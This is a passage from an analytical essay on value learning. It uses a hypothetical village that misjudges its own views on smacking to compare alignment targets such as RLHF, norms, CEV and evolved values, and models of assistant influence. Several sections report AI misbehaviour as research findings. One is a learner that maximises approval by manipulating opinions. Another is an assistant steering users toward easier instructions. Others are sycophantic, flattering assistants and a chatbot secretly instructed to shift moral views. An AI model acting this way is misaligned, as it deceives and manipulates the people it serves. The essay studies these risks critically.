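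*Defending desire-as-belief* (Price, 1989) keeps invariance and changes the thesis. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) explains that Price's reply leads to the formula $V(A)=C(A^\circ\mid A)$, so a person desires $A$ to the degree that she believes $A$ is good, supposing $A$ is true. Learning $A$ doesn't change this number, so the contradiction disappears. Lewis answered that this commits Price to one objective good that every rational person desires. Campbell thinks Price could reply that the standard of goodness may differ from person to person.

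Applied to expectations, Price's formula gives the mother a constant value of 0.8 for a street where parents have stopped smacking. It gives the same value for a street where they still smack, because her credence that the parents think smacking right, if they smack, is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. She would be indifferent between the two streets, since in both the parents probably approve of what they do. This avoids Lewis's contradiction but brings back the circularity, because she no longer has any objection to smacking as such.

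Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes $A^\circ$ stays the same proposition while the person's beliefs change. On some theories of ethics, it does not stay the same. For example, if "smacking is wrong" means "I disapprove of smacking", what makes it true depends on the speaker's state of mind, and may shift just enough to keep desire and belief equal. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it "too easy", since for almost any desire we could find some proposition with a matching probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy reply can still succeed, and that several established theories of ethics make rightness or goodness depend on the agent in this way.

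"Others expect $A$" also depends on the speaker, because Ada's reference network may differ from Ben's. But the proof concerns a single person whose beliefs change, and the opinions of Ada's neighbours do not change just because she learns something about them. This dependence would avoid the proof only if her reference network changed whenever her beliefs did, and such a network would explain her values no better than a reformer's imagined audience explains the reformer's.

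Bradley and Stefánsson offer a simpler objection to equating a desire with a degree of belief. They imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Your credence that saving Ann would be good is, say, 0.95, but saving both seems about twice as desirable. Your credence that saving both would be good would then have to be 1.9, but a credence cannot exceed 1. The same difficulty arises with littering and hitting a child, if the mother is equally sure that her neighbours object to both.

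The natural remedy is to add degrees of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness, and argued that this is consistent with decision theory. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) later proved that this thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. A defender of the identity claim could copy Broome's idea by multiplying the mother's confidence that the neighbours object by how strongly she thinks they object. If she is 95% sure in both cases and puts the strength at 1 for littering and 8 for hitting, her values would be 0.95 and 7.6. But the neighbours' strength of feeling would itself be only an estimate of how strongly other people feel, so nothing would determine the figure of 8.

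### Which claims are affected

Both limits are problems for the identity claim. To avoid Lewis's contradiction, its defenders have to let ends change with beliefs or adopt something like Price's formula, and neither explains why anyone objects to smacking in particular.

Lewis's argument does not apply to the motive-plus-belief claim, which has the same structure as his own Humean view. In the earlier calculation, the 4 that the mother stood to lose in regard represents a desire, and her probability $p$ that most parents thought smacking wrong is a belief. Her reluctance to smack grows as $p$ rises, but it need not equal $p$, and she can learn anything about her neighbours without contradiction.

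Circularity does affect the motive-plus-belief claim if we apply that claim to every moral value of every person. A wish to meet expectations gives people a reason to agree, but no reason to agree on any particular thing. The claim could still be true of almost everyone on a street, as it was of Ben and Cleo. Neither argument affects the behavioural claim, because it is about conduct and allows people to have any values.

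If everybody on the street wanted only to meet expectations, their opposition to smacking could still have begun by accident, like the ban on moving while facing east that arose among Oldenburg and Tan's agents. If it didn't begin by accident, somebody must at some point have had a reason to object other than meeting expectations.

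## What a value learner could aim at

If at least one parent on the street objects to smacking for a reason of her own, a value learner should find out who she is and why she objects. But it has to do this by watching and questioning parents who are all acting on their beliefs about one another.

### One choice, two explanations

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. His choice fits both explanations equally well.

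The same difficulty arises with the mother who stops smacking. In the earlier calculation, her choice depended on $p$, her probability that most parents think smacking wrong, and $c$, the guilt that a smack causes her whatever they think. With the same payoffs, the advantage of holding back is

$$-(1-p)-(2-4p-c)=5p+c-3$$

| | $p$ | $c$ | Advantage of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she stopped | 0.2 | 0 | −2 |
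| After, if only her belief changed | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| After, if only her values changed | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |

Counting her lapses would not help, because value learners often assume that people choose the better option more reliably the bigger its advantage is, and here the advantage is 1 in both cases. Any other combination of $p$ and $c$ in which $5p+c$ equals 4 would produce the same behaviour.

Other evidence could separate the two explanations. A researcher could ask the mother privately what she thinks most parents believe, and pay her for accuracy, as Gavrilets and colleagues did. If her answer is still 0.2, her belief has not changed. The researcher could also observe her in the remote cottage, where she would smack if only her belief had changed and refrain if she had acquired the guilt. Finally, the researcher could give her news that lowers $p$ to 0.1. The advantage of holding back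 would fall to −2.5 for a mother without guilt, who would start smacking again, but only to 0.5 for a mother with a guilt of 3.

Even these tests rely on assumptions about how people's minds work. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a learner needs such assumptions even if it already knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into conduct and includes her biases and mistakes. For any reward function, there is a planner that would produce the same conduct. So a mother who smacks might want approval and pursue it sensibly, want nothing at all and smack anyway, or hate approval and be extremely bad at avoiding it.

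Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot reject the last two explanations as needlessly complicated if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her conduct. The explanation that she wants nothing contains hardly anything else, so it is among the simplest, while a realistic account of her biases takes a longer program. Reversing both her wants and her planner adds very little to the length. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

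Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot get from observation alone. The mother's private answer and her restraint in the cottage are useful evidence only if the learner assumes, for example, that people usually report their beliefs honestly and try to get what they want. We make such assumptions about each other every day, so the result does not make value learning hopeless, but designers have to decide what the learner should treat as a mistake.

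### A village that misjudges itself

In a hypothetical village of 100 parents, 80 privately think smacking is wrong and 20 think it is right, but each believes that 80 of the 100 think it is right, a mistake known as pluralistic ignorance. All of them smack their children, tell visitors that good parents do so, and frown at anyone who doesn't. The village council asks an AI system to learn what the parents value and write a parenting guide based on it. The system's conclusions will depend on the target its designers chose.

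| Target | What the learner would conclude |
|---|---|
| Present conduct and public statements | The villagers value smacking |
| Prevailing norms | Parents here ought to smack |
| The motive for approval | The villagers want approval, and smacking is one way to get it |
| More basic values that explain the rest | Most villagers want approval and do not want their children to suffer |
| What people would endorse with true beliefs about one another | Most villagers would want smacking to end |
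| Evolved concerns that most people share | The villagers care about their children and their standing, which does not settle whether smacking is right |

### Present conduct and prevailing norms

A learner that assumed the villagers' conduct and public statements reflected their values would recommend smacking. Julia Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that most methods of aligning AI systems treat people's preferences as concrete instances of their values. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. If the villagers made these comparisons in front of one another, the trained model would praise smacking.

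Li connects this problem to the attitude-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do, which researchers have discussed since the 1930s. But in the village, what people say in public matches what they do, and both differ from what they think. An anonymous questionnaire would be a much better way to learn what they think. The 80 opponents of smacking believe that most of the village disagrees with them, so their answers cannot just be estimates of what the village thinks, although the 20 supporters' answers could be.

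*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target because they derive from values and norms. It proposes that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that AI systems affecting many people should follow norms those people negotiate. Agreeing on some rules is easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome, and developers who mainly pursue their own interests could still accept the rules.

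The proposal is not to copy whatever norm prevails, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many norms are oppressive. But if this village negotiated a norm at an open meeting, each of the 80 would expect to be in a small minority and might keep quiet, so the meeting could unanimously adopt a rule that most people there reject. A secret ballot would avoid this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow for norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and discuss a stricter standard, that nobody affected could reasonably reject the norm. A child might well have reasonable grounds to reject smacking. But to work out a hypothetical agreement, the learner has to decide whether the imagined negotiators know what their neighbours really think.

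*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) relies more heavily on a community's existing standards. It defines behaviour as normative if people conventionally encourage it by showing approval, or discourage the alternative by showing disapproval. By this definition the village has a norm of smacking, whatever its members privately think. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to act appropriately for each community they serve, so a chatbot might give different advice in a village with different norms.

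Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriateness can be harmful. For example, it can discourage political discussion and so prevent people from learning how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. Similarly, an AI system that always behaved appropriately in the village might change the subject whenever a mother mentioned her doubts, which would help to preserve the mistake. They judge social arrangements by whether they promote "collective flourishing". A designer could use that standard to reject the village's norm, but would need an account of flourishing that did not come from the norm itself.

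A learner also has to decide whose norms to follow. Li describes research by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed how AI should behave and came up with rules that differed from the developers'.

### The motive for approval

If the motive-plus-belief claim is true, the learner should look for the motive behind the smacking. One candidate is Approval Reward, which Byrnes discusses in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*. He does not propose it as a goal for a value learner.

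It would have an obvious flaw as a goal. Suppose the learner tries to maximise the number of other villagers who approve of how each parent treats her children.

| What the learner does | Other villagers who approve of each parent's conduct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 or 20 |
| Tells everyone the truth, and all parents stop smacking | 79 or 80 |
| Persuades everyone that smacking is wrong, and all parents stop | 99 |
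| Persuades everyone that smacking is right, and all parents continue | 99 |

The learner's objective would favour changing people's opinions over telling them the truth, whichever way the opinions changed. The same problem would arise if the learner counted the approval that parents believe they have. Parents already believe that about 80 villagers approve of what they do, so telling them the truth would add almost nothing to that count. Supplying artificial admirers might be even easier than changing opinions. Byrnes has mentioned the possibility that people will become addicted to sycophantic digital friends.

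Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar incentive in AI assistants. If an assistant's reward depends on the instruction it is following, and it adds up rewards over many instructions, it has a reason to manipulate its user into giving easier ones. They suggest designing the assistant to treat outcomes under different instructions as incomparable, so that it has no preference between instructions, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale. A similar design might stop the learner from changing what villagers approve of, but it would not give the learner a reason to correct the villagers' mistake.

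### The values that explain other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks that a learner should find out why people value things. Most people would hate to have a scorpion in their bedroom, although few have ever had the chance to show it by their behaviour. We can predict this because we know that they value their health. More generally, if $o$ is an outcome that affects other outcomes $x_1,\dots,x_n$, its total value to a person is

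$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth to her for its own sake. $\text{Impact}(o,x_i)$ is the difference that she expects $o$ to make through $x_i$. If $x_i$ is worth $v$ when it happens and nothing otherwise, its impact is $v$ multiplied by how much $o$ changes its probability.

Take one of the 80 mothers who privately reject smacking. A neighbour's approval is worth 5 to her, and she thinks that smacking raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Her son's distress is worth −2, and it occurs only if she smacks him. Smacking has no value to her for its own sake, so

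$$V(\text{smack})=0+5(0.8-0.2)-2(1-0)=1$$

The village figures reverse the two probabilities of approval. With true beliefs, she would value smacking at $5(0.2-0.8)-2=-5$.

This lets the learner predict much more than it could from a record of what she does. Suppose someone invents a wristband that gives disobedient children a mild electric shock. No villager has used one, but the learner can predict that this mother would dislike the wristband, and that she might buy it anyway if she thought the neighbours expected her to.

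But the learner now has two values for smacking, 1 and −5, and has to choose between them. De Font-Reaulx raises the same question about someone who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke.

It is also hard to know which values are basic. Suppose another mother has internalised the rule that good parents smack, so that $r(\text{smack})$ is 6. Correcting her beliefs about the neighbours lowers the total only to 1, and she goes on smacking. She may have acquired the rule because she misjudged what the neighbours thought, but the formula treats it as a basic value.

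### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for dealing with values that rest on false beliefs. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but that in another sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition. An AI system would work out people's volitions by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these predictions agreed strongly enough.

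The village is a favourable case for this proposal. Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard the result would be to explain to the person as she is now. The 80 opponents of smacking already think it is wrong, so they would only need to see the survey. Some of the 20 supporters might change their minds if they learned what smacking does to children, but this would take more explaining.

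Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also takes account of people's wishes about themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says this is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. A father in the village might say that he smacks his son for the boy's own good, when he really does it out of temper and wishes he had more patience.

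The 80 opponents would not automatically win. Yudkowsky does not want to settle disagreements by a simple majority, and thinks that a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. If the opponents only mildly disliked smacking while the 20 supporters considered it a sacred duty, the village might have no coherent volition about it. CEV also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the village, the AI system might need much less agreement to refuse to help shame parents who do not smack their children than to help ban smacking.

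Leibo and colleagues object that CEV treats all moral disagreement as coming from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our better selves would reject. They think societies contain deep disagreements that no amount of reflection would remove. This is a good reason to doubt that CEV could settle everything, though Yudkowsky does not assume it could. He says that if humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". In the village, people plainly misunderstand what their neighbours think, but the quarrel between the 80 and the 20 may not come from a misunderstanding.

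The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the main problems with CEV include that it would be very difficult to build and that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, because he had conflated CEV as a starting procedure for an AI with CEV as a description of a good place to live.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a further problem with aiming at what a person would want if she had better information. This target is reasonable if her preferences change only because she learns things, but people can also drift into new values, choose them, or adapt to oppressive surroundings. Their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. If a villager comes to love strictness after years of living among strict people, more facts may not settle whether the learner should follow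 her earlier or later preferences.

### One answer, several or none

Telling villagers what their neighbours think is more complicated than telling Fred where the diamond is, because the villagers may change their own opinions in response, making the figures out of date. An answer is stable only if people still give it when they all know how many others give it.

Let $F(r)$ be the number of villagers who would reject smacking if everyone believed that $r$ of the 100 rejected it. A stable answer is one where

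$$F(r)=r$$

This has the same form as Granovetter's model, but it concerns opinions instead of conduct.

In the original village, everyone believes that 20 people reject smacking, but 80 do, so $F(20)=80$. People who reject a norm when they think they are outnumbered are unlikely to accept it when they find out that they are the majority. If nobody becomes more favourable to smacking on hearing that more people reject it, then $F(80)$ must be at least 80, and the number of opponents will settle between 80 and 100 once everyone knows the truth. So the learner can be fairly confident of the answer here, even without knowing how each person would react.

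In a second hypothetical village, 30 parents reject smacking and 20 support it, whatever others think, while another 50 adopt what they believe to be the majority view. If everyone believes that most people support smacking, 70 will support it, but if everyone believes that most people reject it, 80 will reject it. The villagers are right about the majority in both cases, so the learner cannot choose between the outcomes by correcting their beliefs about one another.

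The learner might ignore the 50 and count only the parents with their own view, which gives 30 to 20 against smacking. This has some appeal, because the 50 add no independent judgement. But the 50 might reply that they value living by their community's standards, and that nobody asked them whether they wanted to give up their vote.

A third village has no stable answer. Forty-five parents always reject smacking, 45 always support it, and ten contrarians oppose whatever they think the majority believes. If most people reject smacking, the contrarians support it, which creates a majority of 55 in favour. The contrarians then switch sides, and the majority is against it again.

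Yudkowsky calls a similar problem within one person "muddle", as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he did not. He uses "spread" for cases where what a person would want is random or too hard to predict. If there is too much of either, his AI system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. That seems the right response to the second village, though waiting does harm if parents go on smacking their children in the meantime.

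Yudkowsky rejects imagining each villager reflecting alone, although doing so would remove some of these difficulties. He thinks that people's influence on one another is part of how they would really develop, and that some of it makes them kinder. He would leave out social influences that people would not want to include. In the second village, the 50 would have to decide whether they wanted to include their habit of following the majority.

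### Evolved concerns that most people share

The essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* offers an alternative to CEV, partly because CEV's extrapolation might not converge or might have more than one possible result. It defines human values as the preferences that evolution gave people as social animals, including a sense of fairness and a liking for parks and seashores. AI systems would then study human values as a scientific question, without first having to settle what is truly good.

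The essay acknowledges that evolved moral intuitions give only a rough, partial ranking of outcomes. They clearly favour fairness and oppose killing everyone, but they leave many questions open, including how to balance individual rights against group cohesion. Many complete rankings are therefore compatible with them, and societies can reasonably choose different ones. In the village, the learner would find that parents care about their children and about their own standing, but it could not determine from this whether to recommend smacking.

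Some evolved values may also depend on circumstances. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that people might have evolved to give more weight to social cohesion if they grow up in a society under threat. If people also evolved to approve of whatever their group approves of, the learner would again be left with a conditional preference, and the group's false beliefs would matter again.

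A critic in the same discussion objected that human values conflict, that some, such as the desire to dominate, are dangerous, and that evolved values probably favour one's own tribe. Concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The author replied that treating the whole species as the tribe makes sense in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances. This is sensible advice, but it is based on prudence about modern conditions, not on what people evolved to want.

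The essay also returns to CEV for cases where evolved values no longer suit people's surroundings. For example, people evolved a love of sugar that now contributes to diabetes. In such cases, the author would want AI systems to discuss with us what we would choose if we were wiser and better informed, though perhaps without extrapolating very far.

A value's evolutionary origin may also be a reason to distrust it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider how evolutionary debunking arguments bear on AI alignment. According to these arguments, we should be less confident in our moral beliefs if evolution would have given them to us whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad favour a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent different moral views and bargain over what to do, so that an AI system would not have to rely entirely on one view.

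### Wei Dai's worry about status

If evolved concerns are compatible with many moralities, something else must determine which one a society adopts. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, worries that competition for status usually determines this, amplifying random aspects of what people value. Dai thinks only careful philosophical reasoning gives us grounds to believe a moral change is for the better.

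The village shows why this would be a problem for a value learner. Suppose the anonymous survey is published and parents stop smacking. Some parents then win admiration by never raising their voices, and others outdo them by never saying no. Soon the village condemns any parent who stops a child from running into the road. At each stage, everyone may know what their neighbours admire, so correcting their beliefs about one another would not prevent this escalation. An AI system that extrapolated how the villagers would grow up together might predict this outcome and adopt it as their considered view.

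One reader complained that people who explain things by status rarely define it, and that status can seem to explain anything. To test Dai's explanation, we would have to measure what a group admires before its morals change, then see whether they change in that direction.

Strimling and his colleagues found a link between changes in American opinion and arguments about harm and fairness, which is some evidence that moral change is not random. Dai could answer that such arguments happen to earn status in the United States today. Even so, a competition for status that rewards people for noticing real harm would be less worrying than one that rewards arbitrary displays.

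Another critic accepted that careful reasoning matters but denied that it is the main source of moral progress. They also credited political activism, psychology and emotional health, and argued that intellectuals have often been the most fervent believers in destructive ideologies. Simple rules such as "don't kill people" can protect us when our reasoning goes wrong. Dai replied that the disasters came from reasoning that was not careful enough. That reply is hard to refute, because we can always blame a bad conclusion on careless reasoning afterwards.

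A third critic doubted that moral questions have correct answers, since people cannot agree on what words like "should" mean. Dai considers this view plausible but far from certain, and thinks deciding whether it is true would itself take careful philosophy.

Dai says that careful, sceptical argument earns status in Dai's own online community, and that this status game must look as absurd to outsiders as any other. Dai does not want people simply to stop caring about status, because that concern seems to support much of human morality. A learner that treated the wish for approval as a mere bias, and removed it from its model of what people want, might also remove much of what makes them keep promises and share.

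Because we know so little about which values are right, Dai recommends preserving our ability to act on a better answer later. In the village, a learner following this advice could publish the anonymous survey and let the parents argue about it. It would avoid locking in either view of smacking, including the one 80 of the parents hold today.

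## When an AI system changes what people expect

An assistant that parents consult every day would have a more lasting effect on the village than a single published survey. When a mother asks the assistant how other parents handle tantrums, its answer becomes part of her evidence about what other parents do. If she then treats her son differently, the assistant learns from her new behaviour and may use it to answer the next parent. The assistant therefore changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

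### How an assistant can slow its user down

Tomašev and colleagues drew on the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models to simulate a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. By default there are 1,000 users, and each user's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions. One dimension is enough to show how the model works. Let $V$ be how wrong a mother thinks smacking is. At every step, four forces turn it into

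$$V'=V+w_x\varepsilon+w_s(\bar V-V)+w_l(E-V)+\alpha(M-V)$$

- **Exploration** ($w_x\varepsilon$) is a small random change.
- **Social influence** pulls her towards $\bar V$, the average of her neighbours' values.
- **Learning** pulls her towards $E$, the values that would serve her best in present conditions.
- **The assistant** pulls her towards $M$, its own estimate of her values.

The assistant updates its estimate by

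$$M'=(1-\lambda)M+\lambda V$$

This makes $M$ a moving average of what she has valued, with recent values counting most. The assistant acts on $M$, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly this draws her values back toward $M$. A mother who has begun to doubt strict parenting might keep getting advice that suits the stricter parent she was last year.

Suppose that conditions change steadily, so that $E$ moves by $v$ at every step. Exploration averages out to zero, and if everyone lags equally, neighbours hold the same values and exert no pull. In the long run, $V$ and $M$ must also move by $v$ per step. Since $M$ moves by $\lambda(V-M)$,

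$$V-M=\frac{v}{\lambda}$$

Meanwhile $V$ moves by $w_l(E-V)-\alpha(V-M)$. Setting this equal to $v$ gives

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w_l}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)=\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w_l}\,v$$

Tomašev and colleagues get the same result, with a minus sign because they measure $V-E$. Their default settings are $w_l=0.05$, $\lambda=0.1$ and a drift of 0.002 per step.

| Assistant's influence | User's distance behind $E$ | Steps behind $E$ |
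|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha=0$) | 0.04 | 20 |
| Weak ($\alpha=0.1$) | 0.08 | 40 |
| Strong ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.24 | 120 |

If a step were a week, the mother would be 20 weeks behind without an assistant and more than two years behind with a strong one. She would have little reason to suspect it, because the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate is 0.02 however strong the assistant's influence. Users in the model abandon an assistant only when that gap grows, and at that size she would still use it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and add that a flattering assistant would make the gap even harder to notice.

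They also prove that, under steady drift, the total error always grows with $\alpha$, so the best assistant would have no influence. This follows almost directly from the design of their basic model, in which the assistant has information only about its user's past values and can tell her nothing new about $E$. A real assistant, though, might tell her about research on smacking years before her neighbours heard of it.

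### Lock-in after a sudden change

Value lock-in means that people stay attached to old values after conditions have changed. To study it, Tomašev and colleagues moved $E$ suddenly and timed how long users took to regain 90% of their earlier utility. Utility in this model depends on how close people and their assistants are to $E$. Recovery took longer when the assistant had more influence. It slowed sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1, because users then felt a strong pull towards an out-of-date estimate. After an especially large shock, a population with $\alpha=0.1$ recovered quickly, while one with $\alpha=0.5$ stayed far from $E$ and kept using its assistants.

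"Lock-in" may be too strong a word, because the strongly influenced users are recovering, though very slowly. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any disturbance in the basic model eventually dies away, and their run ended 120 steps after the shock. With the default settings and no further drift, the equations imply that about 37% of the original gap remains at that point with the strong assistant, 6% with the weak one and almost none without an assistant.

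They propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant reduces its influence while its user is far from $E$ and restores it once she has caught up. In their simulation, users with a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.8 stayed near their old values, while those with an adaptive assistant moved to the new ones. However, when only $\alpha$ was adjusted, the assistant's estimate stayed near the old values, so restoring its influence moved users part of the way back. Also raising $\lambda$ during the change largely prevented this.

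To do any of this, the assistant has to know how far its user is from $E$. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to estimate this distance from some indirect signal. It is hard to think of a good signal for moral values. An assistant that could measure how far a mother's view of smacking was from the best view would already have solved most of the problem of which view to aim at.

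### Best values and mistaken beliefs

The model assumes that each environment has a best set of values, and that people do better the closer their own values are to it. This is reasonable for conventions but can give the wrong answer on moral questions, because a society may reward people for conforming to a bad norm. Benjamin Lay, whom other Quakers expelled for denouncing slavery, would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims, and that an anchor to old values could protect people if society began to abandon human rights.

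In one extension, $E$ also depends on what people value. Institutions slowly adjust to the population's average values, so users who lag behind also hold back their environment. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05 per step, the environment changes at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. A weak assistant reduces this to a third and a strong one to a seventh.

People in this extension still respond to their neighbours' actual values, as they do in DeGroot's model. A mother who privately turned against smacking would influence her neighbours at once in the model, whereas under pluralistic ignorance they would see only her conduct. Private opinion could then change a lot while beliefs about it stayed the same, and conduct could change abruptly when people learned what others really thought. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), which studies pluralistic ignorance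 among language-model agents, describes the human version as both persistent and fragile for this reason. The equations produce a smooth lag, so they represent such an abrupt change poorly.

An assistant could also change what parents expect without giving an opinion about smacking. In the village, 80 of 100 parents privately oppose smacking, but each believes that only 20 do. Suppose a mother asks her assistant how many oppose it, and moves halfway from her own estimate to its answer. If the assistant has learned from what villagers say in public, it will answer that nobody does, and her estimate will fall to 10, which strengthens the mistake. If it has learned from anonymous replies, it will answer 80, and her estimate will rise to 50, a change that could end the mistake.

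Tomašev and colleagues come closest to this in an extension where users learn about the world partly through their assistants. If half of what a user perceives comes through a weak assistant, her lag rises from 40 steps to 90. But the assistant is repeating her own past values to her, whereas the village mother hears a claim about other people. To represent such claims, the model would need a separate variable for what each user believes her neighbours think.

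### How well language models know what people approve of

How much harm or good such an assistant does depends partly on how accurate its answers are. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how appropriate Americans find 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average rating than those of any of the 555 human participants. GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of them.

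The comparison is not quite fair, because the models had to predict the average while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend it by assuming that someone who rates a behaviour is mainly estimating a shared norm, which is close to the motive-plus-belief claim about moral judgement. If the participants were instead giving their own opinions, those who disagreed with the majority would count as inaccurate without being mistaken. The models also made some odd errors, which different models tended to share. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 out of 9, while people rated it at 7.7. A user who checked one assistant's answer against another's might therefore get a wrong answer from both.

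Models do much worse at telling societies apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, they also only weakly matched which societies were more accepting, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting. Asking in the local language helped only a little.

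When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, which came second for the fourth model. Someone in Khartoum who asks what people think of a behaviour without saying where she lives may therefore get something like an American answer. If many people relied on such answers, they would come to overestimate how similar their neighbours are to people elsewhere.

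These studies test knowledge that models gained from text. In NormGym, models had to work out an unfamiliar norm by watching others, and they did much worse.

A model that accurately predicts what people approve of may still be wrong about what they think others approve of. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested this on a worldwide case of pluralistic ignorance. Surveys found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought that only 43% would. Given background data on each of 125 countries, including the share of people willing to give, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted what people thought that share was to within about 5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by about 15. An assistant could use such predictions to find the topics on which people most misjudge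 each other, but the most accurate predictions needed survey data on people's own views.

Predicting how people respond to someone who breaks a norm is a separate skill. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that open-source models overestimated how often people respond by gossiping, by up to 66% when the observer was a slight acquaintance. Using such a model could make a mother who already fears gossip more afraid, and more likely to conform, than the facts justify.

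### Whether their answers change what users expect

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that talking to a chatbot changes people's beliefs about others. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included how much money to share with a stranger. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their choice. Afterwards they guessed what others had chosen, with a bonus for accurate guesses.

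The chatbot was biased towards whatever the participant already favoured, with 62% of the considerations it raised on that side. Even so, it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Their guesses about other people also converged, by 0.11 standard deviations, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that participants treated the chatbot as informative about what others would choose.

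Participants guessed after choosing, so another explanation is that they changed their own minds and then assumed that others thought as they did, as people tended to in the collective-risk games. The guesses were also about what others did, so they measured empirical expectations, not normative ones. To separate these explanations, a researcher could repeat the Saudi experiment with a chatbot that tells some husbands their neighbours' real opinions without giving its own, and then asks the men what they think their neighbours believe.

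There is more evidence that AI can change people's own views, which is a different effect from changing what they expect of others. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot secretly instructed to shift participants' moral judgements did so, and the change lasted at least two weeks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering replies made people more convinced they were in the right in conflicts where most outsiders thought they were wrong. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that auto-complete suggestions can move users' opinions even when users ignore the suggestions. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) found it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots after using one for a period.

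Any of these people may have changed their minds partly because they took the AI's opinion as a sign of what others think. But they may equally have responded to its arguments or to growing familiarity, so the results do not show that AI changes values by changing expectations.

AI systems can also be among the "others" whose conduct people observe. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of AI agents in groups that were trying to agree. A small proportion sped up agreement without changing what the groups agreed on, but larger proportions had effects that were hard to predict. An outsider could mistake a consensus that the agents had influenced for one that people had reached by themselves. A value learner that treated such a consensus as evidence of human values would be learning partly from other AI systems.

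### Governing the influence itself

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that an AI system cannot avoid shaping what people want, so designers should make that influence the thing they govern. They start from three premises: people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values; these change over time; and people form them partly through interaction, including with machines. In their framework, a person's preferences $\theta_t$ and beliefs $b_t$ both change as she uses the system. The system tries to improve her well-being over the whole period, within five limits:

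- **Inner coherence:** it should not set her short-term wants against her deeper values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should approve of the outcome when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
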